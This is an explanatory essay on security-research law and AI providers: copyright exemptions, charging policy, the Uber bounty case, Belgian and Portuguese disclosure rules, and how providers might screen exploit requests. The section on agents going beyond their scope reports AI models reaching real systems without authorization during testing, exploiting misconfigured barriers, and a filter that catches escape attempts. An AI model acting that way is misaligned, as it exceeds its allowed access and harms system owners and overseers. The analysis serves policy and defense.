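A user can offer technical proof of control over a target by changing its settings. For a website, the provider can give the user a random code to add to the domain's records in the domain name system (DNS), the public directory that translates names into network addresses. The provider then looks up the code. Companies that issue security certificates for websites use much the same check. An attacker who has stolen the account that controls the records can pass it. An attacker can also register a new name and point it at someone else's server, so the provider has to check who controls the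 address as well as the name. Asking the user to put the code in a file on the server would help, but an intruder who had already broken in could put it there too.

The administrator might pass the DNS check in five minutes, or in two weeks if another department manages the records. Internal servers often have no public DNS record, and cars and pacemakers don't have one either. For a consultant's test, a provider could issue a code tied to one testing firm, a list of systems and a set of dates, and ask the client to publish it in its DNS records. The provider would then know that whoever controls the domain had agreed to that particular test. The consultant couldn't have forged the agreement alone, because consultants can't change a client's records.

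Even this arrangement might not have prevented the trouble in Iowa, because control is not the same as authority. The court administration might have been able to unlock the courthouse door without having the right to authorize a break-in. Similarly, a junior employee may be able to edit a company's DNS records but lack the right to authorize an attack on its servers.

A user who links her cloud account to the model shows that she can log in to the account, but this proves nothing about the target, because a machine in the account can send commands to almost any address on the internet. The link becomes useful if the provider reads the list of machines in the account and confines the test to them. Those machines may still belong to an employer who never agreed to a test.

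All of this evidence is about a target, so it has the same weakness as proof of ownership when the model only writes code. A provider can use it to limit where an exploit goes only if the provider also controls where the exploit runs.

### Agents that go beyond their scope

An AI agent, a model that carries out a series of actions by itself, can go beyond the systems it is authorized to test without anyone telling it to. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that several of its models, including Mythos 5, had gained unauthorized access to real systems during pre-release security tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. OpenAI also disclosed that its models had reached real systems during safety testing.

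The misunderstanding resembles the one in Iowa, where the two sides also agreed on a test but not on its limits. Anthropic could authorize an attack on its own test environment, but not on the systems at the other end of an internet connection. Authorization was plainly missing, but it is much harder to say whose good faith should count. The copyright regulation and the charging policy are both written for a researcher who decides what to do next, and neither covers software that decides this for her. Nobody can prosecute or sue an agent, so the inquiry has to turn to the people behind it.

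When an agent accesses a system, the obvious person to look to first is the user who gave it the task. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning about Perplexity's shopping agent also points to the user, since the court treated the agent as the user's tool. Suppose a consultant sends an agent to test a client's server, and the agent finds a password for a supplier's database and logs in. The client had no power to authorize that login. But the CFAA offense requires intentional access, so a consultant who never meant the agent to access the database would have a good defense to a criminal charge.

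But good-faith research must also be carried out in a way designed to avoid harm. A user who blocked every address outside the agreed scope before starting comes much closer to that standard than one who only told the agent to stay within scope. A user who discovers that the agent is in the supplier's database and lets it continue can no longer claim good faith.

The provider shares responsibility because it trained the agent and may control the network connection. In its own tests, Anthropic was both the provider and the user, so it could not hold a customer responsible. After the 2026 disclosures, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can claim it was unforeseeable that an agent might leave its scope. If a provider sells security-testing agents without technical limits, it leaves its customers responsible for a risk that it understands better than they do.

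Anthropic has since tightened its own testing with an automated filter, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The filter looks for models that aggressively probe a test environment, try to escape it or unexpectedly get internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched the records of recent internal tests and found no case in which a model broke through the barriers of Anthropic's own testing software to reach outside resources. It did find that models had used gaps in barriers that people had set up wrongly, but without compromising any outside system.

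A provider could offer customers the same kind of control. It can check whether a network address is on the client's list and stop the command if it isn't, though it can't tell from the address whether the client's signature is genuine. This check requires no judgment about anyone's intentions, but it depends on the list being correct. If the client has included a supplier's server by mistake, the agent will attack that server without the supplier's permission, even though the agent stayed within its scope and everyone involved acted in good faith.

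## How do the rules tell harmful testing from harmless testing?

Permission doesn't determine whether a test is harmful. A consultant with a signed contract can still bring down a hospital's network, and an uninvited researcher can look at one web page without changing anything. The copyright exemption and the Justice Department's charging policy therefore also set conditions about harm. These conditions mix the purpose of a test, its method and its result.

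Purpose, method and result often diverge. Suppose the administrator runs the web-server exploit on all two hundred servers at noon on a working day, and twelve of them crash. Her purpose was good, but her method was careless and the result was bad. A thief who tries the same exploit on one server at three in the morning may use good technique and do no damage before someone locks him out. Unlike a court, a provider has to decide before there is any result, and often before it knows the method.

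### Purpose and the word "solely"

The 2015 exemption used the word "solely" twice. It let researchers break a lock solely for good-faith security research, which it defined as accessing a program solely for good-faith testing, investigation or correction. Felten and Halderman asked the Copyright Office to delete both uses. They argued that the word left researchers unsure whether they could also teach from their findings or submit them for peer review, and noted that the Register had given no specific reason for it in 2015 beyond a general wish to follow the language of Section 1201(j). The word stayed in the exemption, and the Justice Department later copied it.

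This is less of a worry if "solely" applies only at the moment of access, because the "primarily" clause already allows lectures and rewards afterwards.

On this reading, however, an extortionist might also qualify, since he may use his access only to look for flaws. The Department of Justice used extortion as its example of bad faith when it announced the charging policy. The "good faith" requirement has to exclude him, and it does so because of what he plans to do with the flaws he finds.

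A bounty and an extortion payment can look alike, since in both a company pays a stranger who has found a security flaw. The bounty hunter and the extortionist may do exactly the same things until they find the flaw. The bounty hunter works under terms the company has published, stops when she has proof, reports the flaw and accepts what the company offers. The extortionist gets hold of something the company is afraid of losing, then demands payment for returning it or staying silent.

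### The Uber payment

In October 2016, hackers got into Uber's private account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. They found login keys for Uber's cloud storage in the code and used them to download the names and driver's license numbers of about 600,000 people. At the time, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was still investigating Uber's security following a 2014 breach in which an intruder had used a similar key to take drivers' data.

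Nobody at Uber told the FTC about the new data theft. According to the Ninth Circuit's *USA v. Sullivan* (2025), Uber's chief security officer, Joseph Sullivan, and a group of staff tracked down the hackers and pressed them to sign a nondisclosure agreement. The agreement described the theft as research under Uber's bug bounty program and did not mention that the hackers had downloaded data. Uber paid them $100,000, and they agreed to delete the data. They first signed with pseudonyms, then signed again with their real names after Uber investigated further.

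Uber's next chief executive found out in 2017, fired Sullivan and made the breach public. One of the hackers, Vasile Mereacre, pleaded guilty in 2019. In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision, the crime of concealing a felony. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, according to Business Law Today (2025).

Sullivan argued on appeal that the agreement had authorized the hackers' access after the fact, so there was no felony to conceal. The Ninth Circuit disagreed. The CFAA applies to someone who "accesses" a computer without authorization, and the court took the present tense to mean that only permission at the time of access counts. Under Sullivan's reading, the court said in a footnote, hackers could steal data, demand a ransom and insist that the company rewrite its bounty terms to cover them. A company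 could also withdraw permission retroactively, making a criminal of a researcher who had been authorized at the time. The court did not decide whether a bounty program can authorize access in advance. In March 2026, Sullivan asked the Supreme Court to review the case, according to the docket in *Joseph Sullivan v. United States* (2026).

Some in the industry feared that the prosecution would make companies wary of paying for reports. Jennie VonCannon, a former federal prosecutor, thought the case was too unusual to have that effect. In the Daily Journal's *9th Circuit panel skeptical of appeal by ex-Uber security chief and attorney*, she pointed to a payment ten times the normal amount, made to people who had taken data while the FTC was investigating the same weakness. She seems right about ordinary bounty programs, because they invite researchers before the research starts.

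The hackers' technique would not have revealed their purpose, because an authorized tester also looks for login keys that programmers left in code. The amount they copied is stronger evidence of their purpose, since one record would have proved the flaw and they took hundreds of thousands. A provider could notice this if its own model did the copying, but not if the model had only explained how to search code for keys.

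Prosecutors described another false bounty in March 2026. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Maryland Man Charged With Defrauding Crypto Exchange Of Over $50 Million*, Jonathan Spalletta took about $1.4 million from the cryptocurrency exchange Uranium Finance in April 2021 by repeating a transaction that paid out too much. He then allegedly extorted the exchange into letting him keep about $386,000 as a "bug bounty" in exchange for returning the rest. The indictment also accused him of taking $53.3 million through a different flaw later that month. A Manhattan jury convicted him of fraud and money laundering, according to Law360's *Cyber Consultant Convicted Of $53M Uranium Finance Heist*. It is unclear from the verdict how the jurors viewed the bounty, but prosecutors had a message in which he called the first attack "a crypto heist". Spalletta worked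 as a cybersecurity consultant, so a provider that decided whom to trust by profession would have trusted him.

### Method and the "controlled environment"

The 2015 exemption required researchers to work in a "controlled environment" set up to protect people from harm. The U.S. Copyright Office added this requirement because safety agencies had raised concerns and researchers accepted that "live" tests, such as those on cars in traffic, were wrong. The Food and Drug Administration had asked for a distinction between bench testing, on a device that no patient uses or will use, and testing a device in clinical use. The Office did not explain what made an environment "controlled".

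Felten and Halderman objected that a researcher who controls every variable in a laboratory can be confident about what caused an effect, but not that it would happen anywhere else. They gave the example of a building's heating and ventilation system, which nobody can move into a laboratory and which a passerby's phone or a change in the weather might disturb. They also wanted to find out whether an attacker could break into voting machines under real conditions, though never while people were voting. A laboratory copy of a city's traffic signals or a hospital's network would have the same limits, because it would lack the old equipment and forgotten settings that often cause problems.

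Felten and Halderman's best example came from the government. In September 2016 an employee of the Department of Homeland Security hacked a Boeing 757 by radio, outside a laboratory and with none of the team on board. They believed he could do this only because Section 1201 has a separate exception for government work, which has no condition about the testing environment. University researchers and their graduate students did face that condition. The professors said they might accept some legal risk themselves but found it hard to justify exposing students to it.

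The Center for Democracy & Technology (2018), a digital rights group, described a flaw that would let an attacker steer a car and work its brakes. The researchers who found the flaw made their results public, and Chrysler recalled more than 1.4 million vehicles. Academics had found similar flaws under more controlled conditions. The publicity may have led to the recall, so this comparison doesn't prove that realistic tests do more good.

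Copyright owners opposed the change. In a joint filing, the group Joint Creators complained that the researchers wanted to "delete nearly every limitation from the exemption" using almost the same arguments as three years earlier. The complaint had some force, since Felten and Halderman had asked the Office to remove the whole condition, including the duty to avoid harm. They argued that researchers already follow strict customs because funders and journals reject work that ignores them and federal rules protect human subjects. That may be true of professors, but the exemption also covers hobbyists, whom no journal supervises.

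The 2018 rule removed only the word "controlled", so researchers could now work in the field, provided they designed the environment to avoid harm. Passive monitoring probably benefited most, because the researcher controls almost nothing but doesn't interfere with the devices. She records the messages they send in ordinary use to see how well they are encrypted.

### Careful design and actual damage

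A rule that requires people to design tests to avoid harm is easier to apply than one that requires them to cause none. An outsider can assess the design before the test begins, from the plan and from what the tester knew. Whether the test does harm may depend on something nobody knows yet, such as a failing disk in an old server. A strict duty to cause no harm would punish a careful tester if that disk failed during her test, but not a reckless tester who happened to cause no damage.

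The phrase "any harm" is still a problem, because every test of a working system carries some risk. The clause makes sense only if it is read as requiring reasonable precautions. The administrator could try the web-server exploit on a spare machine and check her backups, then test one server at a time at night with a colleague ready to restart it.

A model can build some precautions into the exploit. The program could run a harmless command, such as one that prints the server's version number, and then stop. It could also reject any address that isn't on the administrator's list and wait between attempts. The administrator loses nothing, since the printed version number proves the flaw as well as a hidden back door would. But the thief can replace the harmless command and delete the list, perhaps by changing two or three lines, so these precautions prevent accidents by honest users much better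 than they prevent crime.

Prosecutors can wait to bring charges until they know what happened. Under the charging policy, they weigh the harm the victim suffered, and in the Uranium case they had nearly five years to measure it. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York could state the amount taken in each theft, report that the exchange had shut down for lack of funds, and count the cryptocurrency that investigators had seized in 2025, then worth about $31 million. Even so, a small loss doesn't excuse a crime. Uber's hackers committed theirs when they entered without permission and took the data, whether or not they later deleted it.

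A provider seldom learns any of this. Even when the model runs the exploit, the provider may see that a server has stopped responding but not whether anyone was relying on it. Sometimes a victim or the police report an attack later. The provider can then close the account and treat similar requests more strictly, which may protect other people.

A provider therefore has to judge requests by their expected damage, based on how bad the consequences could plausibly be and how likely they are. It has one advantage over a court because it sees thousands of similar requests rather than a single case. If it learned that one kind of request had repeatedly led to attacks, it could change its rule for everyone. But most victims never find out which tool an attacker used, so the provider would not learn about many of these attacks.

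### What a provider can see

In 2015 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned the U.S. Copyright Office that it is hard to tell good-faith researchers from "malevolent third-party actors". The FDA can inspect companies and demand their records, but an AI provider has only the clues in the table below, all of which honest users also produce.

| What the provider sees | What it may suggest | Honest work that looks the same |
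|---|---|---|
| A technique for hiding from security software | The user doesn't want the victim to notice | A red team checking whether the defenders notice |
| Many unrelated targets | An attack on anyone with the flaw | A research scan of the whole internet |
| Functions that delete backups or lock files | Extortion or sabotage | A rehearsal on machines with made-up data |
| A stated wish to do harm | An attack | A joke, a scene in a novel or a ransom note the user received |
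| Later requests to sort stolen records or draft a demand for money | The user has already attacked someone | A company investigating a theft of its own data |

The number of targets tells a provider little unless it also knows what they are. The administrator has two hundred servers, and a thief might have a list of two hundred addresses. Public registration records may show whether the addresses belong to one company or to two hundred, although many small firms rent addresses from the same hosting company. A provider that sees only code can easily miss the kind of target, because the same program can run in a home appliance and in a factory. In 2015 the U.S. Copyright Office allowed research on such a program when the researcher ran it on the consumer device, but not on the industrial one. A provider couldn't have applied that rule to a user who pasted in the program and asked for an exploit.

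A user's later requests are often the best evidence of purpose, but they come after the model has helped. For example, a user might get an exploit from the model, then return days later with a company's customer records and ask for a letter threatening to sell them. Extortion is easier to spot than most crimes because the extortionist has to write to the victim. The provider can refuse to write the letter, close the account, and perhaps warn the company if the records identify it. However, a thief who expects this will write the letter himself or use a separate account for the exploit.

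Signs of harmful intent are stronger evidence when they appear together. Many honest testers ask how to avoid security software or how to delete backups, but few ask for both, against a company they can't name, while refusing to try the program on a test machine first.

### Banning an act whatever the purpose

Providers ban some acts regardless of purpose. Anthropic, for example, bans denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data even for customers it has approved for advanced work. It can enforce these bans by recognizing the act, without guessing why someone wants to do it.

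The 2015 copyright exemption likewise excluded implants meant for patients, however good the researcher's purpose. Rapid7 criticized several of the exemption's other limits but called this one "pretty reasonable". Researchers could buy or borrow another implant of the same model, so the rule did little to limit their work and protected people who could die if a test went wrong.

Bans on flooding and destruction have a similar justification, because few defenders need an AI model to write such tools, though some do. A theater may flood its own website before ticket sales open to learn how many visitors it can handle. A bank may want a program that locks files the way ransomware does, so that its staff can practice restoring them. An administrator may need to destroy the data on three hundred old laptops before selling them.

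The ban does little harm to the theater, which can use ordinary load-testing software. It does more harm to researchers who find flaws that only make a program crash. If a single malformed message stops a web server, the obvious way to prove it is with a program that sends the message, but that program is also a denial-of-service tool. A provider that reads its ban broadly would refuse to help demonstrate this whole category of vulnerabilities.

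A provider could narrow the ban by allowing a program that crashes one server on a test machine but not one that attacks thousands of addresses. It could also let owners flood their own systems, but then it would have to find out who owns a system or has permission to test it, and the ban would no longer be simple to apply. Attackers can also split a banned tool into separate requests that look harmless because each has everyday uses, such as listing the files on a disk, encrypting a file, and deleting the original.

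Felten and Halderman argued that legal limits of this sort deter researchers but not criminals, because criminals don't care about the exemption. The argument is weaker against an AI provider's ban, because a refusal withholds the tool even from people who don't fear the law, at least until they find another model.

### When users announce harm

Stated intent is a poor filter because it is easy to hide. A thief only has to leave his purpose out of the request, and if he does mention it and the model refuses, he learns what to omit next time. The filter also catches some harmless people, such as an employee venting about his boss, a novelist, or a trainer writing a scenario for a class.

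But a provider that ignored such statements would be helping people who had just said they meant to hurt someone, and it couldn't claim afterwards that it had no way of knowing. The rule also places very little burden on honest testers, since they rarely claim to be criminals, and the novelist can explain what she is writing.

A statement of bad intent is also better evidence than a statement of good intent, because people have a reason to lie to get an exploit but hardly ever have a reason to tell a lie that would get them refused. Similarly, Spalletta's message about a heist was useful to prosecutors because he gained nothing by inventing it. Paige Thompson, who took data from Capital One, had also bragged to friends online. Some criminals will be just as careless about what they write to a chatbot.

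A provider should therefore refuse when a user announces harm, but it shouldn't assume that a user who announces nothing is honest. It also has to decide how long such a statement counts. If a user says he wants to ruin his former employer, and a minute later says he has permission for a test, the second message shouldn't cancel the first. A new conversation an hour later shouldn't cancel it either, or anyone could evade the rule by starting one. A remark from two years ago is weaker evidence. A shared team account is harder still to judge, because the person who made the threat may not be the one asking for an exploit the next morning.

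## Must researchers report what they find?

Under US law, a researcher who finds a flaw can usually keep it to herself. Neither the copyright exemption nor the Justice Department's charging policy requires her to tell the manufacturer. Belgium and Portugal do require a report, and a researcher there loses her protection if she doesn't make one. A report is appealing as a test of good faith because other people can confirm when it was made and who received it.

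A duty to report would hardly affect the request for the web-server exploit, because the software's maker has already published that flaw. The only thing left to report is that a particular server still lacks the fix. The duty matters much more when a user asks a model to look for flaws that nobody has found yet.

### The disclosure factors of 1998

Congress made disclosure relevant to both permanent exceptions without requiring it. Under Section 1201(g), which covers encryption research, a court considers whether and when the researcher notified the copyright owner of her findings. It also considers whether she spread the information in a way likely to advance knowledge of encryption or in a way that helps people infringe copyright. A researcher who sends the publisher her paper a month before a conference does well on both factors, unlike one who posts a tool for copying films and tells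 nobody.

Section 1201(j), on security testing, has two factors about the results (reproduced by Digital Law Online). The first is whether the tester used them "solely to promote the security of the owner or operator" of the computer, or shared them directly with its developer. Either is enough, so this factor favors a consultant who tells only her client. The second is whether the tester used or kept the results in a way that doesn't help anyone infringe copyright or break another law, including by violating privacy or breaching security. This factor could count against a tester who leaves her notes on an open server, even if she never meant to publish them.

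Neither provision sets a deadline for reporting. A researcher who tells nobody may still qualify, because a court weighs these factors with others. The EFF said in 2015 that researchers might decide not to notify a copyright owner if they expected a hostile response.

According to the U.S. Copyright Office, the Register found in 2015 that the security-testing factors fit modern research poorly. Researchers usually want to advance their field as well as protect one owner, so they can't say they use their results "solely" for that owner. It may also be impossible to tell who the developer is. A smart lock, for example, might run code from a dozen companies and several volunteer projects.

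### The manufacturers' request in 2015

Opponents of the 2015 exemption asked the Register to make researchers notify the developer or manufacturer before telling the public. They argued that without such a rule, researchers could decide on their own to publish a flaw before any device had been fixed. BSA, the software trade group, pointed out that the researchers had told the company first in all of their own examples. On that view, the rule would only require what careful researchers already did.

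For some products, even a long period of notice might not be enough. The Intellectual Property Owners Association said that developing a change to a medical device and getting federal approval could take one to two years, and that patients would be at greater risk if the flaw became public during that time.

The researchers disagreed about whether reporting should be required. Some opposed any requirement because good-faith researchers already followed published guidelines, and because companies could ignore a private report if its author had no right to publish. Matthew Green, a cryptographer, argued that forbidding publication for a fixed time after notice would restrict speech that the First Amendment protects. Others would have accepted a flexible standard. Blaze testified that it is sometimes wiser to warn the public at once than to wait for the manufacturer to respond. A group that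 included Bellovin suggested using international standards for handling vulnerabilities as a guide. When opponents objected that those standards weren't freely available, the group wrote out practices that it said matched them.

The hearings also produced evidence of what can happen after a researcher gives notice. *Library of Congress DMCA exemption hearings* (Tushnet, 2015) describes the testimony of a witness who had found serious flaws in a chip used in a large wireless payment system and in car security. He had expected the manufacturer to discuss the flaws and perhaps adopt his team's repairs. Instead, the company spent heavily on trying to stop publication and raised the prospect of an expensive lawsuit under Section 1201. This is one side's account of one case, but the Register concluded from the whole record that companies that cooperate with researchers may have reasons to delay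 their results or keep them from the public.

The opponents also weakened their own request. They didn't want the Office to endorse particular disclosure practices and preferred the case-by-case factors of Section 1201(j). BSA acknowledged that the right timing for disclosure depends on the flaw. General Motors agreed that any disclosure standard could raise First Amendment issues, although it thought the Constitution gave only limited protection to publishing vulnerabilities.

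The Register favored responsible disclosure but declined to make it a condition of the exemption. Researchers and companies disagreed too much about the proper standard, a definite rule might raise constitutional problems, and copyright law did not settle the question. She left the matter to other laws, regulators and industry custom. The final rule in the Federal Register (2015) also describes opinion as sharply divided.

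The constitutional objection doesn't apply to a private AI provider. The First Amendment limits the government, so Anthropic or OpenAI could require customers to report flaws as a term of service. The disagreement over timing is harder to avoid, because a provider would have to choose one rule for pacemakers, websites and free software that volunteers maintain in their spare time.

### What "used primarily to promote" requires

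The Register did not adopt a duty to report. She adopted a condition that researchers use their findings primarily to promote the security or safety of the class of devices, or of the people who use them. She said this reflected the basic intent of Section 1201(j), but the condition is looser than the statute because "primarily" replaces "solely" and the research may benefit everyone who uses the device, not just one owner.

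The condition still affects how a researcher publishes. The Register wrote that bad-faith activities, "including irresponsible disclosure", would take the research outside the exemption, but she didn't define the term. Someone who posts a working exploit for a pacemaker the day they find the flaw, without telling anyone who could fix it, would probably lose protection. But if criminals were already using the flaw, an immediate warning might protect more patients than silence would.

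A researcher can satisfy the condition by telling the manufacturer, building a defense, or warning buyers after the manufacturer ignores her. Selling the exploit to a broker whose customers break into phones is much harder to defend, because the finding is then used mainly to attack the phones' owners. The hardest case is a researcher who does nothing with her finding. She hasn't used it for security or for anything else, and the text doesn't make clear whether she has met the condition. She is unlikely to be sued, because the manufacturer will probably never hear of her work.

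In 2018, Felten and Halderman asked the Office to delete this clause, but the Office kept it, and the charging policy has a similar one. A federal prosecutor can therefore consider how a researcher handled her findings, but can't treat silence alone as proof of bad faith.

### Belgium's 24-hour rule

Belgium has allowed people to test systems without the owner's permission since February 15, 2023, according to a government announcement. The rules are now part of an April 2024 law. They protect any person or company testing a system located in Belgium, wherever the owner is based.

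In return, the researcher must report quickly. Under guidance that the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium (CCB) updated in August 2025, she must send a short notice to both the responsible organization and the CCB within 24 hours of discovering a potential vulnerability. A full report, with the exact steps to reproduce the flaw, is due within 72 hours. The time runs from when she should reasonably have known of the flaw, allowing a reasonable period to check it. If she misses the deadlines, she gets no protection, however careful her test was.

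She also gives up control over publication. Without the CCB's consent, she can't reveal the organization, the systems, the flaw or how to exploit it to anyone outside the research, though she may discuss that type of flaw in general terms. To publish, she makes a formal request, and the CCB discusses a date with her and the organization. The CCB's management then decides, considering how severe the flaw is, how likely others are to find it and whether a fix is in place. If it hasn't decided within 90 days, she may assume it has no objection.

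Other conditions limit the test itself. Depending on the circumstances, researchers may enter a computer, copy data and write hacking tools, if they do only what is needed to prove the flaw. Using malware, flooding a system with traffic, phishing, stealing passwords and deleting data will usually count as excessive. Researchers need a written agreement before testing the systems of the police, the military, the intelligence services, the courts, the most sensitive nuclear sites or the CCB itself.

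A researcher who meets all of these conditions is better protected than an American who tests a stranger's server without permission, because the American depends on a prosecutor choosing not to bring charges and can still be sued. But only the judicial authorities, not the CCB, can decide whether the researcher met the conditions. The protection also doesn't extend to other countries, which is a problem when a Belgian company keeps part of its system on a server in Ireland.

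### Portugal, the Netherlands and unfinished reforms

Portugal adopted a similar exchange in Decree-Law 125/2025. The government published it on December 4, 2025, to take effect on April 3, 2026, according to CIBERIA's *New Cybersecurity Law in Portugal*. The table compares the American charging policy with the Belgian guidance and the Portuguese rules, which Hackread's *New Portuguese Law Shields Ethical Hackers from Prosecution* describes.

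| | Belgium | Portugal | US charging policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | Immunity from listed criminal offenses and civil claims | Listed acts are not punishable | Federal prosecutors should decline the case |
| Who must receive a report | The organization and the CCB | The system's owner, the data protection regulator and the national cybersecurity center | Nobody |
| Deadline | 24 hours for a notice, 72 hours for a full report | Promptly | None |
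| Payment | Only if the organization agreed to it beforehand | Nothing beyond normal professional pay | Allowed if security remains the main use of the findings |
| Data collected in the test | Delete within a reasonable time after the report | Keep secret, and delete within 10 days of the fix | No specific rule |

Portugal's limit on payment may cause trouble for independent bounty hunters. A salaried tester can point to her wages as normal professional pay, but a freelancer who lives on rewards has no fixed wage to compare them with. The ten-day rule is easier to apply, but the ten days start only when the owner fixes the flaw. A researcher whose report goes unanswered might therefore have to guard the data for years.

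Dutch researchers, like American ones, depend on prosecutors choosing not to charge them. Valéry Vander Geeten, a legal officer at the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium (CCB), told The Daily Swig that Dutch prosecutors have indicated that they won't prosecute ethical hackers (*New legal protections for security researchers could be the strongest*). He considered Belgium's rules the most comprehensive in the European Union, though his agency runs them. The Dutch prosecutors' policy has no 24-hour reporting deadline. It directs them to consider whether the hacker served an important public interest, went further than necessary, or could have used a less intrusive method. A prompt report helps on all three points but isn't decisive.

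Britain and Germany have both considered changing their hacking laws. In December 2025, the British security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government intended to update the Computer Misuse Act and was exploring a statutory defense for researchers who follow certain rules, Hackread reported. Courts would apply such a defense, so it would bind prosecutors, unlike the American and Dutch policies. Germany's Justice Ministry published a draft in November 2024 that would have protected someone who broke into a system intending to find a flaw and report it to the operator, the manufacturer or the federal cybersecurity office. The governing coalition collapsed the same week, and the draft did not become law before the next election.

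Under the German wording, protection would have depended on what the researcher intended at the time of the break-in. This is more lenient toward someone who falls ill and reports a week late, but it brings back the problem of proving intent, which Belgium's deadline largely avoids.

### What a report proves

Most thieves have a reason not to report a flaw, because the owner may fix it and shut them out. A prompt report is therefore better evidence of good faith than a statement of good intentions, which a thief can make without losing anything. A court can also check a report easily, because the organization can produce the message and the date it arrived.

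But an extortionist also tells the company about its flaw, since he can't be paid otherwise. Belgium deals with this by forbidding researchers to seek payment that the organization hasn't already agreed to. A thief could also report a minor flaw and keep a serious one secret, or steal a database and then report how he got in, and the company couldn't tell from his report what else he had found or taken.

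Silence is even weaker evidence, because honest people have reasons to keep quiet. Sanne Maasakkers, a security specialist at the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre, told The Hague that some organizations press charges against people who report flaws, and that the risk discourages others from reporting. A researcher who has seen a colleague charged may decide not to report a flaw, and if reporting were compulsory, she would lose the protection she needs.

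Compulsory reporting also gives the recipient some power over the researcher. If she must tell the manufacturer and can't publish until it has a fix, a manufacturer that doesn't want to pay for repairs can delay. Meanwhile, buyers keep using a product they might have avoided or disconnected. The chip maker in the 2015 testimony had no such rule to rely on and raised the prospect of a lawsuit instead.

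The Belgian system avoids the worst of this by leaving the decision on publication to a public agency. The manufacturer can argue for more time but can't veto the paper, and the 90-day limit means the CCB can't block it by doing nothing. The CCB could still side with a company too readily, and it has an obvious conflict of interest when the flaw is in a government system. A researcher who publishes against its decision risks prosecution for the original break-in, which is a much heavier penalty than a manufacturer could impose by contract.

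Requiring a report to only one party may also be too little when the flaw is in widely used software. The CCB recommends that researchers report a flaw to it when other organizations might be affected, which makes sense because the first company told may not know who else uses the software. American law leaves researchers to work out for themselves who else to tell.

### Faster discovery and the PHP flaws

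These timetables assume that a flaw will stay secret for a while if the person who found it says nothing. AI models make that less likely, because anyone with access to a similar model can run the same search on the same code. These models may also shorten the time an attacker needs to turn a rumor or a published fix into an exploit.

Security researchers used OpenAI and Google models to audit the code of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, and privately reported two critical flaws (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, 2026). Word of the flaws leaked early, and PHP shipped emergency fixes on October 21, 2026. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

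By October 26, attacks had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). The case is therefore better evidence that leaks have become disruptive than that they now lead to disaster. Site owners went partly offline because of the leak, which the researchers who had followed the rules couldn't prevent.

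A stricter duty to report would not have helped either, because the researchers did report the flaw. Details leaked between its discovery and the fix, and every additional person who must receive a report might leak it. Portugal's three mandatory recipients could be a disadvantage for a flaw this serious.

The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium (2025) stated that attackers now generally exploit zero-days, flaws for which no fix exists yet, in less than 24 hours. If so, they can exploit a flaw before a Belgian researcher's first notice is due. A 90-day wait for permission to publish looks long by comparison, but a shorter wait isn't always safer. Publication helps people who can disconnect a device or install a fix, but a pacemaker patient can do neither, so in that case it mostly helps the attacker.

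Large numbers of findings cause a different problem. A user who lets a model examine public software overnight might have forty potential flaws by morning. Belgian researchers can combine one organization's flaws in a single report, but they have to report to each organization separately, and the deadline is the same however many flaws they find. The allowance for a reasonable period of checking would help, since many of the forty may be false alarms. Otherwise the recipients would have to sort the real flaws from the rest, and for free software the recipient is often one unpaid person.

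Providers face the same choice about when to publish flaws that their own models find in other people's software. OpenAI's June 2025 policy set no fixed date for publication, because the company expected its models to find more flaws, and more complex ones that would take longer to repair. Anthropic's March 2026 principles followed the customary limit of about 90 days, though the company said it might have to adjust them as models improved. An open-ended timetable gives volunteers with a long queue of reports more time, but it puts less pressure on a wealthy company that would rather wait.

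A provider has another reason not to wait too long to report a flaw its model found. It sells access to that model, so the longer it waits, the greater the risk that a customer will find the same flaw and keep it secret. The provider can reduce this risk by searching popular programs itself before it releases a new model and giving maintainers the results early.

### Reports as a reason for later access

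A provider can't use disclosure to decide whether to help with a user's first request, since there is nothing to disclose until the model has helped. It could ask her to promise to report whatever she finds, but a thief could make the same promise. If she later asks the model to draft a report to a manufacturer, the provider still won't know whether she sent it unless she has connected the model to her email.

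When a model finds an unknown flaw in a popular program, the provider could notify the maintainer automatically, which would make the flaw less useful to a thief. But the user might be the maintainer, or a consultant whose contract forbids her to tell anyone except her client. The finding might also be a false alarm. Many companies would stop using a model if its provider passed on information about their code, so automatic reports seem practical only for public software, and only if users agree to them in advance.

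Past reports are more useful evidence. Anthropic already accepts a recent credit in the CVE catalog as evidence of a testing firm's standing, and a provider could give similar weight to a manufacturer's public thanks or a record on a bounty platform. Other people produce this evidence, so a user can't simply type it into a prompt. It also shows what the user did after finding a flaw, which a passport or a certificate doesn't.

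A credit can be weaker evidence than it looks. The provider has to check that the applicant is the person named in it, for instance by asking her to post a code from the account that made the report. A patient criminal could also use a model to find a few trivial flaws, report them, and use the credits to get help with something worse. Providers can make this harder by checking how serious the flaws were and whether the recipients confirmed them, and by giving more weight to a record that goes back several years, to before models made such reports easy to produce.

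A rule that depends on credits hurts newcomers most. The student with an old server on her desk has never reported anything, and she may need the model's help to find her first flaw. If the provider requires a record before it helps her, she can only build one with weaker tools, while an established researcher keeps adding to hers. A provider can avoid this by making reports one of several ways to qualify. It could also let newcomers work on an isolated machine that it controls, and count the flaws they find and report there toward their record.

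Researchers who work under confidentiality agreements have the opposite problem, because they may have long records that nobody can see. A consultant's findings usually go to her client, which doesn't want to publicize them, and private bounty programs often forbid researchers to discuss their reports. The public catalog mainly lists flaws in widely used software and seldom covers a mistake in one company's website, so someone who has spent ten years protecting banks could have fewer credits than a hobbyist who tests routers.

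Anonymous reporters are in a similar position. Belgium lets people report without giving their names, and the CCB promises to keep a researcher's identity confidential if she asks and has followed the rules. A researcher who stays unnamed because she fears a lawsuit gets no public credit. She could show a provider the CCB's acknowledgment, but it proves only that she sent a report, because the agency doesn't have to confirm that the flaw is real.

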